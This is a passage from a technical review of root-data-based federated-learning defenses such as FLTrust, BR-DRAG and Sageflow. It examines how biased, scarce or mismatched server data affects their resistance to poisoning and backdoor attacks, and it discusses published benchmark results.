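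Chance may also have affected the results, which give a single error rate for each setting and no range over repeated runs. On Fashion-MNIST at a bias of 0.6, the error is lower with label flipping (0.12) than with no attack (0.15), so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. Near the point where training collapses, though, a difference that small could decide the outcome. The skewed MNIST model does collapse under the Krum attack at the next setting, a bias of 0.8, where its error is 0.86. Skew may therefore have slightly shifted the bias at which training collapses, but these results don't show that skewed clients protect against the attack.

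### A second test, on shopping data

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) repeated the bias test with a new attack and a different kind of data. The compromised clients never communicate with each other. Each one trains honestly, then shifts the result in the reverse direction by an amount estimated from how far the global model moved in past rounds. The attacker knows nothing about the server's defense or about other clients.

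The Purchase dataset records customers' purchases as 600 yes-or-no features and sorts the customers into 100 classes. Mouri and colleagues divided it evenly among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and gave the server 100 root examples. They define attack impact as the percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack. The last column is the accuracy without an attack minus the attack impact.

| Bias probability | Accuracy without attack (%) | Attack impact (points) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
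|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91 | 8.83 | 65.08 |
| 0.3 | 71.52 | 9.95 | 61.57 |
| 0.5 | 68.50 | 10.25 | 58.25 |
| 0.7 | 61.90 | 14.82 | 47.08 |
| 0.9 | 60.22 | 17.11 | 43.11 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the root data becomes more biased, but it does not collapse even at a bias of 0.9. This may be partly because the clients are alike and the attack is not designed to beat FLTrust. Most of the damage comes from the bias itself. Between the lowest and highest bias settings, accuracy falls by 22 points under attack and by nearly 14 points when no client is malicious.

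These results also show roughly when a biased root dataset becomes worse than none. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the updates closest to their neighbours, uses no root data and reaches about 57% accuracy against the same attack on the same dataset. FLTrust is slightly more accurate than Multi-Krum at a bias of 0.5 but ten percentage points less accurate at 0.7.

The bias values are not comparable with those in the FLTrust experiments. With 100 classes, an even share is 0.01, so the lowest bias, 0.1, gives one class ten times its share. Ten of the 100 root examples come from that class, which leaves 90 for the other 99 classes, so at least nine classes have no examples. At a bias of 0.9, at least 89 classes have none, yet accuracy without an attack is still 60%. The likely reason is again that the clients all hold the same mix of data, so a poor root dataset cannot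 favour one honest client over another.

After this test, Mouri and colleagues used a bias of 0.1 in all their other FLTrust experiments. In their main comparison, FLTrust was the most consistent defense against the attacks they tried, and they recommend it wherever a server can collect a small trusted dataset. They also warn that it is "highly sensitive" to the proportion of each class in the root data. On their ten-class datasets, a bias of 0.1 means no bias, so FLTrust's good results there depend on a root dataset that closely matches the clients' data.

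### What the bias test leaves out

In both tests, the root examples come from the same source as the clients' data. A 7 in the MNIST root dataset looks like the clients' 7s, so there is no feature mismatch at any level of bias. The tolerance up to a bias of 0.4 therefore applies only to skewed class shares in root data that otherwise matches the clients' data. A server that collected its own examples would probably have both class bias and feature mismatch.

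The FLTrust test also always over-represents the same single class, which is the digit 1 in MNIST and trousers in Fashion-MNIST. Both are among the easiest classes to recognise, so a model fits them quickly and the reference update shrinks quickly too. Bias towards a harder class, such as shirts, which resemble pullovers and coats, might do more damage or less. Root data collected in practice could easily have too many examples of several classes and none of several others.

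The experiments also don't separate bias from scarcity. With 100 root examples and a bias of 0.8, the other nine classes share 20 examples, or two or three each. The model may be failing because class 1 is too common or because the other classes are too rare to give a useful direction. Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples, but only without bias. A root dataset of 1,000 examples with a bias of 0.8 would have about 22 examples of each other class, more than twice as many as the unbiased dataset of 100, so if FLTrust still failed, scarcity could not be the cause.

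The error rates also don't show which clients lost influence. Cao and colleagues do not report the honest clients' trust scores or the model's accuracy on each class. When the error on skewed MNIST rises from 0.05 to 0.11, the model may have become slightly worse on every digit, or it may have lost more than half of its accuracy on one digit and none on the rest, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images. The second would be much worse for the clients who hold images of that digit.

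Researchers have done little to fill these gaps, although the designers of FLEST, a later scoring rule, compared it with FLTrust at a bias of 0.8. More often, researchers avoid the problem by choosing good root data. In *Federated Art Chase*, the server's root dataset has 100 images of each of ten classes, set aside from clean data that the provider had already used to train the first stage of its model. This choice is sensible for a provider that has such data, but the results show only how FLTrust performs with balanced classes.

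### The narrow range of client data in defense papers

Most papers also try only one or two ways of making the clients differ. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, compared the experiments behind 11 earlier defenses and looked for five kinds of non-IID data. Three of these change the classes each client holds:

- the split controlled by q, as in the FLTrust experiments
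- the Dirichlet split
- a split that gives every client a fixed number of classes, such as two

Of the other two splits, one adds random noise of different strengths to clients' examples, as a simple form of feature skew, and the other gives clients different amounts of data. No paper used either of these. Eight of the 11 defenses were tested with the q split. Seven were tested with only one kind of split, and none with more than two. The comparison lists FLTrust under the q split alone, but this leaves out the HAR dataset, whose clients are real people who presumably walk and sit differently.

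How the data is split among clients greatly affects how well FLTrust resists backdoors. Lyu and colleagues tested it against five backdoor attacks under all five kinds of non-IID data, with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and ten clients per round. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacks' average success rate was 9% under a mild q split (q = 0.3) and 22% when each client had only two classes. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 9% and 15%. All five attacks succeeded more often with two classes per client on both datasets.

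In the one-hot model, one reason is that even with balanced root data, an honest client scores 0.83 under the q split but only 0.45 if it holds two classes in equal amounts. The lower score gives any attacker with a positive score a larger share of the weight.

Unequal amounts of data also made backdoors more successful, while added noise had little effect. The noise result is weak evidence about feature mismatch, because noisy pictures of the same clothes differ much less from the root data than pictures from another camera or country might. The figures come from researchers presenting a competing defense, GeminiGuard, which kept the backdoor success rate at about 1% or less in all of these tests.

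GeminiGuard feeds the same server examples to every client's model and compares the models' internal responses with one another, so clients do not have to match the server's data. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the server's Fashion-MNIST images with handwritten Japanese characters, the success rate of one backdoor attack never exceeded 1%. FLTrust cannot use unrelated data in this way, because its reference update has to come from training on the task itself.

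The problem extends beyond defenses that use root data. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers and found that around 30% used only MNIST, a dataset on which models are hard to poison, and that 40% used simplistic attacks. In the FLTrust test without attackers, MNIST also understates the danger of bias. At a bias of 0.8, the model still works on MNIST with either kind of client but has collapsed on CIFAR-10. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that papers differ so much in their datasets, splits, attacks and measures that it is hard to compare defenses or judge how they would perform in real use. A server operator can't treat a bias of 0.4 as a general safety limit, because that figure comes from one defense, a handful of datasets and mostly one way of dividing them.

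## Root data with too few examples or missing classes

FLTrust needs few root examples if they come from the same source as the clients' data. Cao and colleagues varied the size of an unbiased root dataset from 50 to 500 images on MNIST with skewed clients (q = 0.5). With 100 images, FLTrust's error rate under each attack was close to that of federated averaging without an attack, and the Scaling attack's backdoor almost never worked. Larger root datasets brought only slight improvements.

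### Why a hundred images can be enough

Sampling error probably does little harm because it affects all honest clients about equally. It adds a roughly random component to the reference update, and in a model with many thousands of parameters, a random direction is almost at right angles to every client update. The honest clients' cosine similarities to the reference therefore all shrink by about the same factor, which cancels when FLTrust divides by the total score. However, FLTrust's proven bound allows for far more harm from small root datasets.

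A missing class is more serious, because it lowers some honest clients' scores much more than others'. If ten classes are equally common, a random draw of 100 examples misses at least one class about 0.03% of the time, compared with about 5% for 50 examples and 79% for 20.

A model trained on the hundred images alone still made about four times as many errors as FLTrust, so they are a poor substitute for the clients' data. Including the reference update in the average with a trust score of 1 raised the error only to between 0.08 and 0.10 under most attacks, but the model collapsed under the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues attribute the worse results to the small root dataset, whose update takes weight away from honest clients.

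That explanation seems incomplete. If the 80 honest clients had an average trust score of 0.3, the server's update would have only about 4% of the weight, which seems too little to cause such a collapse by itself.

### Seven images for ten digits

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the server far less data. Its root dataset is 0.01% of the full dataset. For MNIST, that is seven of 70,000 images, so at least three of the ten digits are missing. For GTSRB, which has about 52,000 traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, it is about five images, and at least 38 classes are missing.

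Unlike FLTrust, FedGuard sends these images to every client, and each client trains on 100 copies of them along with its own data. The server then compares how confidently each client's model and a reference model classify the images, and excludes clients whose results look like those of poisoned models. Honest clients therefore have some training data in common with the server, however unusual their own data are.

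Jiang and colleagues compared FedGuard with other defenses, giving those that need root data the same number of images. They used 30 clients, 90% of them malicious, with seven kinds of attack in every round. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent for clients with similar data and for clients whose data was split with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01.

| Dataset | Client data | FLTrust | Loss-based rejection | Median | FedGuard |
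|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Similar | 26.2 | 9.7 | 75.7 | 96.2 |
| MNIST | Skewed | 27.4 | 9.6 | 64.0 | 92.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Similar | 23.6 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 87.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Skewed | 46.6 | 9.8 | 56.1 | 84.3 |
| GTSRB | Similar | 3.3 | 97.8 | 0.4 | 97.8 |
| GTSRB | Skewed | 0.3 | 86.7 | 0.3 | 87.3 |

FLTrust fails in every row, including those where the clients have similar data, so client skew cannot be the only cause. The share of attackers may not be the main cause either, because Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust with 100 root images withstood the older attacks on MNIST even when 90% of clients were malicious. But Jiang and colleagues also changed the attacks, the number of clients and the amount of local training, and did not repeat the test with a larger root dataset. Their results are consistent with seven images being too few, but they don't isolate the effect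 of root dataset size.

Loss-based rejection adds to the doubt. With the same five or so images, it does almost as well as FedGuard on GTSRB but no better than guessing on MNIST. It is given the number of malicious clients on all three datasets, so that advantage alone can't explain the difference between GTSRB and MNIST.

The skewed results are also hard to interpret. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, one client usually receives most of the examples of a class, so the three honest clients should together hold about one of the ten digits. FedGuard could hardly have reached 92.9% on MNIST with such data. Either the split was less skewed, or different clients were malicious in different rounds.

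In a smaller MNIST test with eight clients, seven of them malicious, FLTrust reached 57.9%. Over ten rounds, it never accepted the clients that reversed their updates or planted a backdoor. It accepted the client with false labels in nine rounds and a client that added slight noise to its model in all ten. A tiny root dataset can still expose crude attacks, but it is much less useful against updates that resemble honest ones.

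### A thousand images kept from earlier training

*Federated Art Chase* studies the fine-tuning of a sketch classifier and gives the server a balanced root dataset of 1,000 sketches, ten times FLTrust's default. Each of the ten clients has between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, so the server has about as much data as the smallest client.

With this root dataset, FLTrust stopped most of the damage from partial attacks. When 30% of clients planted a backdoor, the backdoor succeeded 21.9% of the time with federated averaging and 1.8% with FLTrust. With 50% malicious clients, the rates were 31.3% and 4.0%. When 30% of clients flipped labels, the model mistook circles for donuts 12.6% of the time with federated averaging and 0.8% with FLTrust, close to the 0.6% seen without an attack. Accuracy on ordinary sketches did not fall measurably.

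Although the root dataset was balanced, honest clients had average trust scores of only about 0.4. Feature mismatch may be part of the reason, because the experiment gave clients the sketches that were hardest for the central model to classify. That model classified 97.7% of ordinary sketches correctly but only 90.3% of the clients' training sketches. The clients also had different mixtures of classes. Every client still received a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded any of them. Malicious clients' scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.29, which reduced their influence.

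The accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether the clients' unusual sketches still improved the model, because the test images come from the same source as the root dataset. *Federated Art Chase* acknowledges that this favours the defense. If FLTrust had limited what the model could learn from the clients' harder sketches, accuracy on ordinary ones might not have changed.

### Missing classes do more harm than a small total

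*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) varies the number of root examples and the number of classes separately. Its defense, Grad-BANT, scores each client by the dot product of the client's gradient and the root data's gradient, minus a penalty for the client gradient's length, much like the penalty in Zeno's loss score. It weights clients with positive scores by those scores, smoothed over rounds, and ignores the other clients. If no client has a positive score, the model does not change in that round.

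In these experiments, all clients had similar data and 60% of them were malicious. Accuracy depended little on the size of the root dataset but heavily on how many classes it covered. The best accuracy was 82.8% when the root data covered five of the ten classes and 16.0% when they covered two. For comparison, the federated model reached 91.3% under favourable conditions, and training on 1,500 root images alone gave 60.9%.

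If the classes are equally common, a model that recognizes only five of the ten cannexceed 50% accuracy. The model with five root classes reached 82.8%, so it must have learnt much about the other five from the clients. With two root classes, accuracy was below the 20% that recognizing those two perfectly would give.

The honest clients had similar data, so the missing classes could not have favoured one over another. A more likely cause is that training stopped too early. Once the model fits the few root classes, the root gradient shrinks, and so does its dot product with each client's gradient. The clients' gradients remain long because the model does not yet fit the other classes, so the length penalty can push every honest score below zero.

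The accompanying theorem includes mismatch explicitly and does not require a convex loss. If f is the clients' overall loss and f₀ is the loss on the root data, it assumes that at every model x,

‖∇f₀(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ η₀ + η₁‖∇f(x)‖², with η₁ < 1

When clients send uncompressed messages, the bound on the average squared gradient includes the term 2η₀/(1 − η₁), which does not shrink with more training rounds.

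The one-hot model shows how missing classes affect the assumption. Suppose the clients have ten equally common classes, and the root data have m of them in equal shares. At the first step, the left side of the inequality is (10/m − 1) times ‖∇f‖². The multiple is 0.25 with eight root classes, 1 with five and 4 with two. With five or fewer, the inequality can hold only if η₀ is positive, so the theorem allows a lasting error. Adding more examples of the same classes does not change these multiples.

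Splitting root data into separate sets for different client groups, as FoggyTrust does, makes coverage harder to maintain because each set has fewer examples.

### BR-DRAG: correcting updates instead of down-weighting them

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BR-DRAG, which gives every client equal weight but changes the direction of updates that disagree with the reference update.

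The idea comes from *DRAG* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which aims to stop clients with different data from drifting apart. The basic method pulls each client update towards a running average of past global updates. Attackers can corrupt that average, so the version for use under attack takes its direction from a root dataset instead. BR-DRAG develops that version.

In each round, the server computes the reference update g₀ and rescales every client update gᵢ to its length, as in FLTrust, which gives ḡᵢ. It then calculates how strongly to pull each update towards g₀:

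λᵢ = c(1 − cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The corrected update is a mixture of the client's rescaled update and the reference update:

vᵢ = (1 − λᵢ)ḡᵢ + λᵢg₀

Finally, the server averages the corrected updates without weighting and adds the result to the model. Xiao and colleagues set c to 0.5 in their experiments. At that value, an update that points the same way as g₀ stays unchanged, a perpendicular one becomes an equal mixture of itself and g₀, and one that points the opposite way becomes g₀.

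In the earlier three-client example, where the root data have no class C, the honest C specialist's update has a cosine of 0.174 with the reference update. Its λ is 0.41, so BR-DRAG keeps 59% of its signal on class C. FLTrust keeps 24%, compared with an equal-weight average of the rescaled updates. The ratio of correct to wrong signal on class C is 4.7 to 1 with BR-DRAG, 2.1 to 1 with FLTrust and 7.3 to 1 with equal weights. BR-DRAG is therefore fairer to the specialist, but it leaves the attacker's update almost unchanged because the attacker agrees with the root data here.

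### Tests with smaller, corrupted and incomplete root data

Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of flaw in the root data. The clients' data were strongly skewed, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, and malicious clients multiplied their updates by random numbers.

The first test varied the root dataset from 2,000 to 6,000 examples. Accuracy fell as the dataset became smaller, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to a less accurate reference direction. But even the smallest set is 20 times FLTrust's default of 100 and four times the largest that Cao and colleagues tried. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless describe their own default of 3,000 as typical of earlier work such as FLTrust. Their test therefore doesn't show how BR-DRAG performs with root datasets small enough to be practical to collect by hand.

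In the second test, they corrupted up to 10% of a 3,000-example root dataset. Accuracy fell again, but BR-DRAG with 5% corruption did about as well as their version of FLTrust with clean root data.

The third test removed classes 1, 2 and 3 from the root data and left the clients' data unchanged. BR-DRAG became less accurate, but Xiao and colleagues report that it still outperformed FLTrust with a complete root dataset.

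The severity of this third test is unclear because the dataset is CIFAR-100 in the text but CIFAR-10 in the figure caption. Three missing classes are 3% of CIFAR-100 but 30% of CIFAR-10, so complete failure on them would lower overall accuracy by at most 3 or 30 percentage points, respectively. The test measures only overall accuracy, not accuracy on the missing classes. The discrepancy also affects the size test, because 3,000 balanced examples provide 300 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 30 on CIFAR-100.

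In all three tests, Xiao and colleagues filter out outliers and examples with suspicious labels before drawing equal numbers from each class. The filtering protects the root dataset from poisoning, but it could also remove genuine examples that look unusual, such as those held by atypical honest clients.

### Did BR-DRAG beat FLTrust?

The comparison depends on how Xiao and colleagues implemented FLTrust. In the description of their experiments, each client's contribution is

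max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)) ‖gᵢ‖ g₀/‖g₀‖

This rule replaces the direction of the client's update with the reference direction and keeps the update's length. FLTrust instead keeps the direction and replaces the length, and it also divides by the total trust score.

With the formula as printed, every contribution points along g₀, so the clients can change only how far the model moves. The model therefore learns nothing from the clients about classes missing from the root data. The formula also removes FLTrust's protection against oversized updates, which matters here because some attackers enlarge their updates at random.

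Xiao and colleagues describe FLTrust correctly elsewhere in the paper, so the formula may be a misprint. If they ran it as printed, their third test compares BR-DRAG, using incomplete root data and the clients' updates, with a model trained almost entirely on the server's examples. Such a model is easy to beat. In experiments by Shestakov and colleagues, training on root images alone was about 30 percentage points less accurate than federated training. The same doubt applies to BR-DRAG's reported leads of 13.4 and 9.8 points over FLTrust on CIFAR-10, in tests where malicious clients reversed their updates.

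Xiao and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that changes one component of a method, by replacing BR-DRAG's correction with FLTrust's clipped cosine, so that each client contributed max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))ḡᵢ. This version keeps the client's direction and uses the right length. BR-DRAG was more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and malicious clients that reversed their updates.

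The ablation is better evidence than the comparison with the printed FLTrust formula, but it divides the sum by the number of clients, while FLTrust divides it by the total trust score. Suppose seven honest clients each have a cosine of 0.2 and three attackers have negative cosines. The trust scores add up to 1.4, so dividing by ten instead makes the step about seven times shorter. BR-DRAG's steps do not shrink in this way, so its advantage could come partly from longer steps. A fair test would divide by the total score or tune the step size separately for each method.

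Xiao and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to BR-DRAG's treatment of updates with negative cosines, which they say it reverses and uses. With c = 0.5, however, BR-DRAG does not reverse any updates, because it multiplies each client's update by 1 − λᵢ, which is never negative at that setting. It replaces an update that directly opposes g₀, so any useful information in that update is lost, as in FLTrust.

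### Why the correction passes on the root data's bias

With c = 0.5, the part of a corrected update that points along g₀ has length

((1 + cos²(gᵢ, g₀)) / 2) ‖g₀‖

The component of each client's contribution along the reference update g₀ is always between half the length of g₀ and its full length, whatever the client sends. The average therefore moves the model at least half the length of g₀ in that direction every round. Even if every client is malicious, they cannot move the model backwards along g₀.

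Honest clients cannot prevent that movement either, even when the model is already the best one for their combined data. FLTrust has the same problem, but it can move the model less. If every client has a cosine of 0.2, FLTrust moves the model 0.2 of a reference step along g₀, compared with 0.52 for BR-DRAG.

In the earlier shared-feature example, with two honest clients and no class C in the root data, FLTrust lowers the predicted probability of C from the correct 45% to about 10%, while BR-DRAG lowers it towards zero. BR-DRAG replaces any client update that opposes the reference update g₀ with g₀ itself, and any update that agrees with g₀ equals it after rescaling. So although both clients remain in the average, the model learns only from the root data.

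The bias does less damage when classes use separate features. In the one-hot example, g₀ contains nothing about class C, so pulling the specialist's update towards g₀ weakens the correct signal without adding a wrong one. BR-DRAG may therefore help atypical clients whose data mostly add to what the root data contain, and harm those whose data conflict with the root data.

A smaller c would preserve more of every client's update, whether honest or malicious. According to the theory behind BR-DRAG, c should increase with the share of malicious clients, which makes the model more dependent on the root data. The convergence bound has no term for the harm this dependence can cause, because the analysis treats gradients on the root data as gradients of the clients' overall loss.

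## Root images from another domain: MNIST and SVHN

If a server collects its own root images, they may look different from the clients' images, which is a separate problem from having too few images or missing some classes. Two experiments test this difference in appearance with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In one, the server holds SVHN images while the clients hold MNIST. In the other, the server keeps MNIST while some clients switch to SVHN.

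MNIST contains handwritten digits, while SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, cropped around single digits. Both datasets have the same ten classes, so the mismatch is mainly in features. A 7 in MNIST is a pale pen stroke on a black background, while a 7 in SVHN may be a brass numeral on a brick wall, with part of the next digit showing at the edge.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, found that little carries over between such datasets. They trained a model by federated averaging on three datasets of digits, including MNIST, and tested it on SVHN, which was not used in training. Its accuracy was 13.91%, compared with about 10% for guessing. When MNIST was the unseen dataset, accuracy was 32.60%. SVHN is also a hard dataset, since accuracy on it was only 34.68% even when an SVHN client took part in training.

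### House numbers on the server, handwriting on the clients

The same survey benchmarks several defenses, two of which, FLTrust and Sageflow, use SVHN as root data. The ten clients hold either MNIST or USPS, a smaller collection of digits from American mail. Two or four of the clients are malicious. Without an attack, plain training reaches 99.41% accuracy on MNIST and 96.70% on USPS at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

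The benchmark has four attacks. In pair flipping, a malicious client relabels half of its examples in each class as one other class, and in symmetric flipping it spreads the false labels evenly over all the other classes. Random noise replaces the client's update with random numbers. Min-Sum pushes the update in a harmful direction while keeping it about as close to the honest updates as they are to one another.

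Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, first with two malicious clients and then with four, at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. DnC is included because it uses no root data.

| Clients' data | Attack | FLTrust | Sageflow | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pair flipping | 11.35 / 11.35 | 99.28 / 99.03 | 99.33 / 99.07 |
| MNIST | Symmetric flipping | 11.35 / 70.09 | 98.86 / 98.75 | 99.31 / 98.99 |
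| MNIST | Random noise | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.76 / 96.75 | 99.31 / 98.97 |
| MNIST | Min-Sum | 61.57 / 12.99 | 98.59 / 92.85 | 99.19 / 99.20 |
| USPS | Pair flipping | 13.15 / 13.15 | 95.36 / 94.34 | 95.94 / 95.16 |
| USPS | Symmetric flipping | 60.41 / 52.83 | 94.08 / 92.32 | 95.86 / 94.70 |
| USPS | Random noise | 36.53 / 13.15 | 92.40 / 78.20 | 95.73 / 94.60 |
| USPS | Min-Sum | 13.15 / 15.04 | 87.07 / 14.09 | 95.34 / 94.51 |

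The recurring 11.35% is the share of ones in MNIST's test images, so the model is probably predicting "1" for every image, as it did with heavily biased root data. The same check works for USPS, where Stanford University lists 2,007 test images, of which 264 (13.15%) are ones. A model that always predicted 0, the most common digit in USPS, would have scored 17.89%. FLTrust's model ended up at either 11.35% or 13.15% in 21 of its 32 runs, including those at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3.

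Always answering "1" seems to be a common way for these models to fail, and the SVHN root data may not be the cause. Multi-Krum, which uses no root data, also ends at exactly 11.35% or 13.15% accuracy in several of the same tests. The SVHN root data also has some class bias, since many house numbers begin with 1 and ones make up about 19% of SVHN's training images.

### How Sageflow uses the same images

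*Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) is designed to handle slow clients as well as malicious ones. Its defense against malicious clients has two steps, both of which run each client's model on the root data without training on that data.

The first step is a filter based on entropy, a measure of how undecided a model is. If client k's model gives class c the probability p_c on an image, the entropy for that image is

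−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀)

This is 0 when the model is certain and ln 10, about 2.30, when it gives every digit the same probability. The server averages the entropy over the root images and drops any client whose average is above a threshold. It then averages the remaining models, giving client k a weight proportional to

m_k / (F_k)^δ

where m_k is the client's number of examples, F_k is its model's loss on the root data, and δ controls how sharply a high loss reduces the weight.

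The steps catch different attacks. If an attacker multiplies all the model's parameters by −0.1, the outputs shrink towards zero and the model gives all ten digits almost equal probabilities, with a loss near 2.30. If an honest client has only two of the ten digits, and its model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on those two and 0.01 on the other eight, its average loss on balanced root data is 3.71. A loss score would rank the attacker above the honest client. The entropy filter can tell them apart, because the honest model is confident even when it is wrong. Label flipping is the reverse case, because the attacker's model is as confident as an honest one but its false answers raise its loss.

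Park and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and gave each client two classes. Against the −0.1 attack on Fashion-MNIST, Sageflow reached 86.65% accuracy, while RFA, which combines updates through a kind of median and needs no root data, reached 68.01%. The root data were a random 2% of the training set, so they matched the clients' data.

In later runs, Park and colleagues compared Sageflow with FLTrust, with slow clients also present. On Fashion-MNIST, the two methods reached 86.5% and 86.6% accuracy when the root data had equal class shares. Unequal class shares lowered Sageflow to 85.6% and FLTrust to 81.5%. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust failed even with balanced root data, reaching 10% accuracy against Sageflow's 66.5%. They varied the size and class balance of the root data but not its domain, so the SVHN benchmark is a new kind of test for Sageflow as well.

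### Why these scores may survive a change of domain

Sageflow never trains on the root data. SVHN can change how much weight each client gets, but the new model is still an average of models trained on the clients' handwritten digits. FLTrust always moves the model partly in the reference direction, which here comes from house numbers.

Sageflow also fails less severely. Suppose that on matched root data an honest model has a loss of 0.1 and an attacker's model a loss of 0.7. With δ = 5, the value in the benchmark, the honest client gets 7⁵ = 16,807 times the attacker's weight. On SVHN, both models do badly, and the losses might be 2.5 and 3.0. The honest client then gets only 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times the attacker's weight. Two attackers among ten equal-sized clients would hold 9% of the total weight, compared with 20% in a plain average. The defense is much weaker, but the worst likely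 outcome is close to federated averaging, which works well as long as the attack is mild.

This may explain much of Sageflow's 99% under pair flipping, where the malicious clients still label half of their examples correctly. It can't explain the results under random noise, which should ruin a plain average. SVHN images were apparently good enough to detect a model that random noise had stopped from working at all.

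FLTrust's cosines have no such fallback. An update learnt from house numbers may be nearly orthogonal to one learnt from handwritten digits. Suppose three honest clients have cosines of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01 with the SVHN reference update, and an attacker has 0.03. These differences could easily be due to chance. FLTrust still sets the negative cosine to zero and divides the others by their total, which gives the attacker half of the weight and one honest client none.

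The length of the reference update could do as much damage as its direction, because FLTrust rescales every client update to that length. Root data that the model already fits make the reference too short, while SVHN should make it too long, since a model that is learning handwriting keeps making errors on house numbers. Late in training, an honest update is short and largely noise, so stretching it amplifies the noise. Huang and colleagues also had the server train for 20 epochs (passes through its data) in each round, while the clients trained for ten, which would lengthen the reference further. Capping the length while keeping the trust scores would show which problem matters more.

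Sageflow's own weak point here is its entropy threshold. Honest models are likely to make less confident predictions on unfamiliar images, so a threshold chosen on matched data could remove them. Park and colleagues found that values between 1 and 2 worked, while Huang and colleagues used a very lenient 2.2. At 2.2, a model would pass if it gave one digit a probability of just 0.26 and divided the rest evenly, whereas a threshold of 1 would require about 0.78. The lenient setting probably protected honest clients from the change of domain but left most of the defense to the loss weights.

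Those weights can hurt honest clients too. If one honest client's handwriting led to a loss of 3.5 on SVHN while the others had 2.5, its weight would fall to less than a fifth of theirs. The server can't tell from the SVHN loss whether a client is dishonest or just unusual.

### Is SVHN really to blame?

Huang and colleagues give no result for FLTrust with SVHN and only honest clients. Without it, readers can't separate the damage caused by the root data from the damage caused by the attackers, or tell from the benchmark how honest clients fared.

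Another strange result is that FLTrust's accuracy sometimes rises when there are more attackers. With MNIST clients and symmetric flipping, it rises from 11.35% to 70.09% when the number of malicious clients goes from two to four. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, it rises from 11.35% to 67.29% under symmetric flipping and to 78.68% under pair flipping. More attackers should not improve accuracy, so training was probably so unstable that small differences decided whether the model recovered. With one fixed random seed per setting, there is no way to tell how often it would recover.

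The backdoor results were different. With MNIST clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, FLTrust kept 95.31% accuracy and the backdoor succeeded only 8.71% of the time. Sageflow reached 99.17% accuracy, but the backdoor succeeded 98.70% of the time. Huang and colleagues don't restate the root dataset for these runs, but it was presumably SVHN again, since they leave both methods out of the CIFAR-10 tests here too.

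If so, root images of house numbers don't always make FLTrust's accuracy collapse on handwritten digits. The backdoor runs are also the closest to a run without attackers, because a backdoor is meant to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. Judging roughly by those runs, the mismatch lowers FLTrust's accuracy by a few percentage points on MNIST and by far more on USPS, where it was between 60% and 72%.

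Sageflow fails against the backdoor because a backdoored model gives normal, confident answers to images without the trigger, so the attack doesn't show in the model's entropy or loss. Park and colleagues had already found that Sageflow stops backdoor attacks that enlarge the update but only slows down those that don't.

 

DnC, which uses no root data, stayed within about two and a half points of attack-free accuracy in every row of the table. In this benchmark, having no root data was better than having root data from the wrong domain.

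*ATR-Bench* (Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues, 2025) also covers FLTrust and Sageflow and is organised much like the benchmark by Huang and colleagues. It should count as a second test of SVHN root data only if its figures come from new runs.

### Root data that go out of date

Root data that match the clients' data today may not match next year. A hospital's patients change with the local population or with a disease outbreak, and new hospitals bring their own patients. Someone would have to keep collecting new root data, and the server can't detect when the old data stop being representative.

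One way to avoid the mismatch is to take the root data from the clients. Park and colleagues describe a method, DiverseFL, in which every client sends the server a sample of its data, and the server compares each client's update with one trained on that client's sample. The server therefore judges a client with unusual data against that same kind of data. But this gives up the clients' privacy, and a malicious client can corrupt its sample as well as its update.

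*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) keeps the clients' data hidden using secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. A client splits each number into random pieces that add up to it and distributes the pieces among the computers. Each piece alone looks like noise, but the computers can add and multiply the hidden numbers by working on the pieces. This also removes the conflict between scoring clients and encrypting their updates, because nobody has to see an individual update to score it.

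Each round of SLVR works as follows:

1. Every client secretly shares its new model and a few of its own examples.
2. The computers pick a random committee of 2c + 1 clients to check each model, where c is the assumed number of malicious clients.
3. For each committee member, they calculate the accuracy of the new model on that member's examples, minus the accuracy of the previous global model on the same examples.
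4. They discard the c/2 highest and c/2 lowest of these scores and average the rest.
5. They drop the c clients with the lowest averages, along with any update much longer than the median, and combine the others.

Only the combined model is revealed. The clients can share new examples in every round, so the data used for checking change along with the clients.

### Handwriting on the server, house numbers on the clients

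To test this, Choi and colleagues start with 100 clients that all hold MNIST. The defenses that need root data get a fixed set of 10,000 MNIST images. In one version of the test, 20 randomly chosen clients switch to SVHN every 250 rounds. In the other, 20 new clients with SVHN join at the same interval. They also run both versions with changes every 100 rounds. They convert SVHN's house-number images to greyscale and shrink them to MNIST's size, which removes some of the difference between the datasets.

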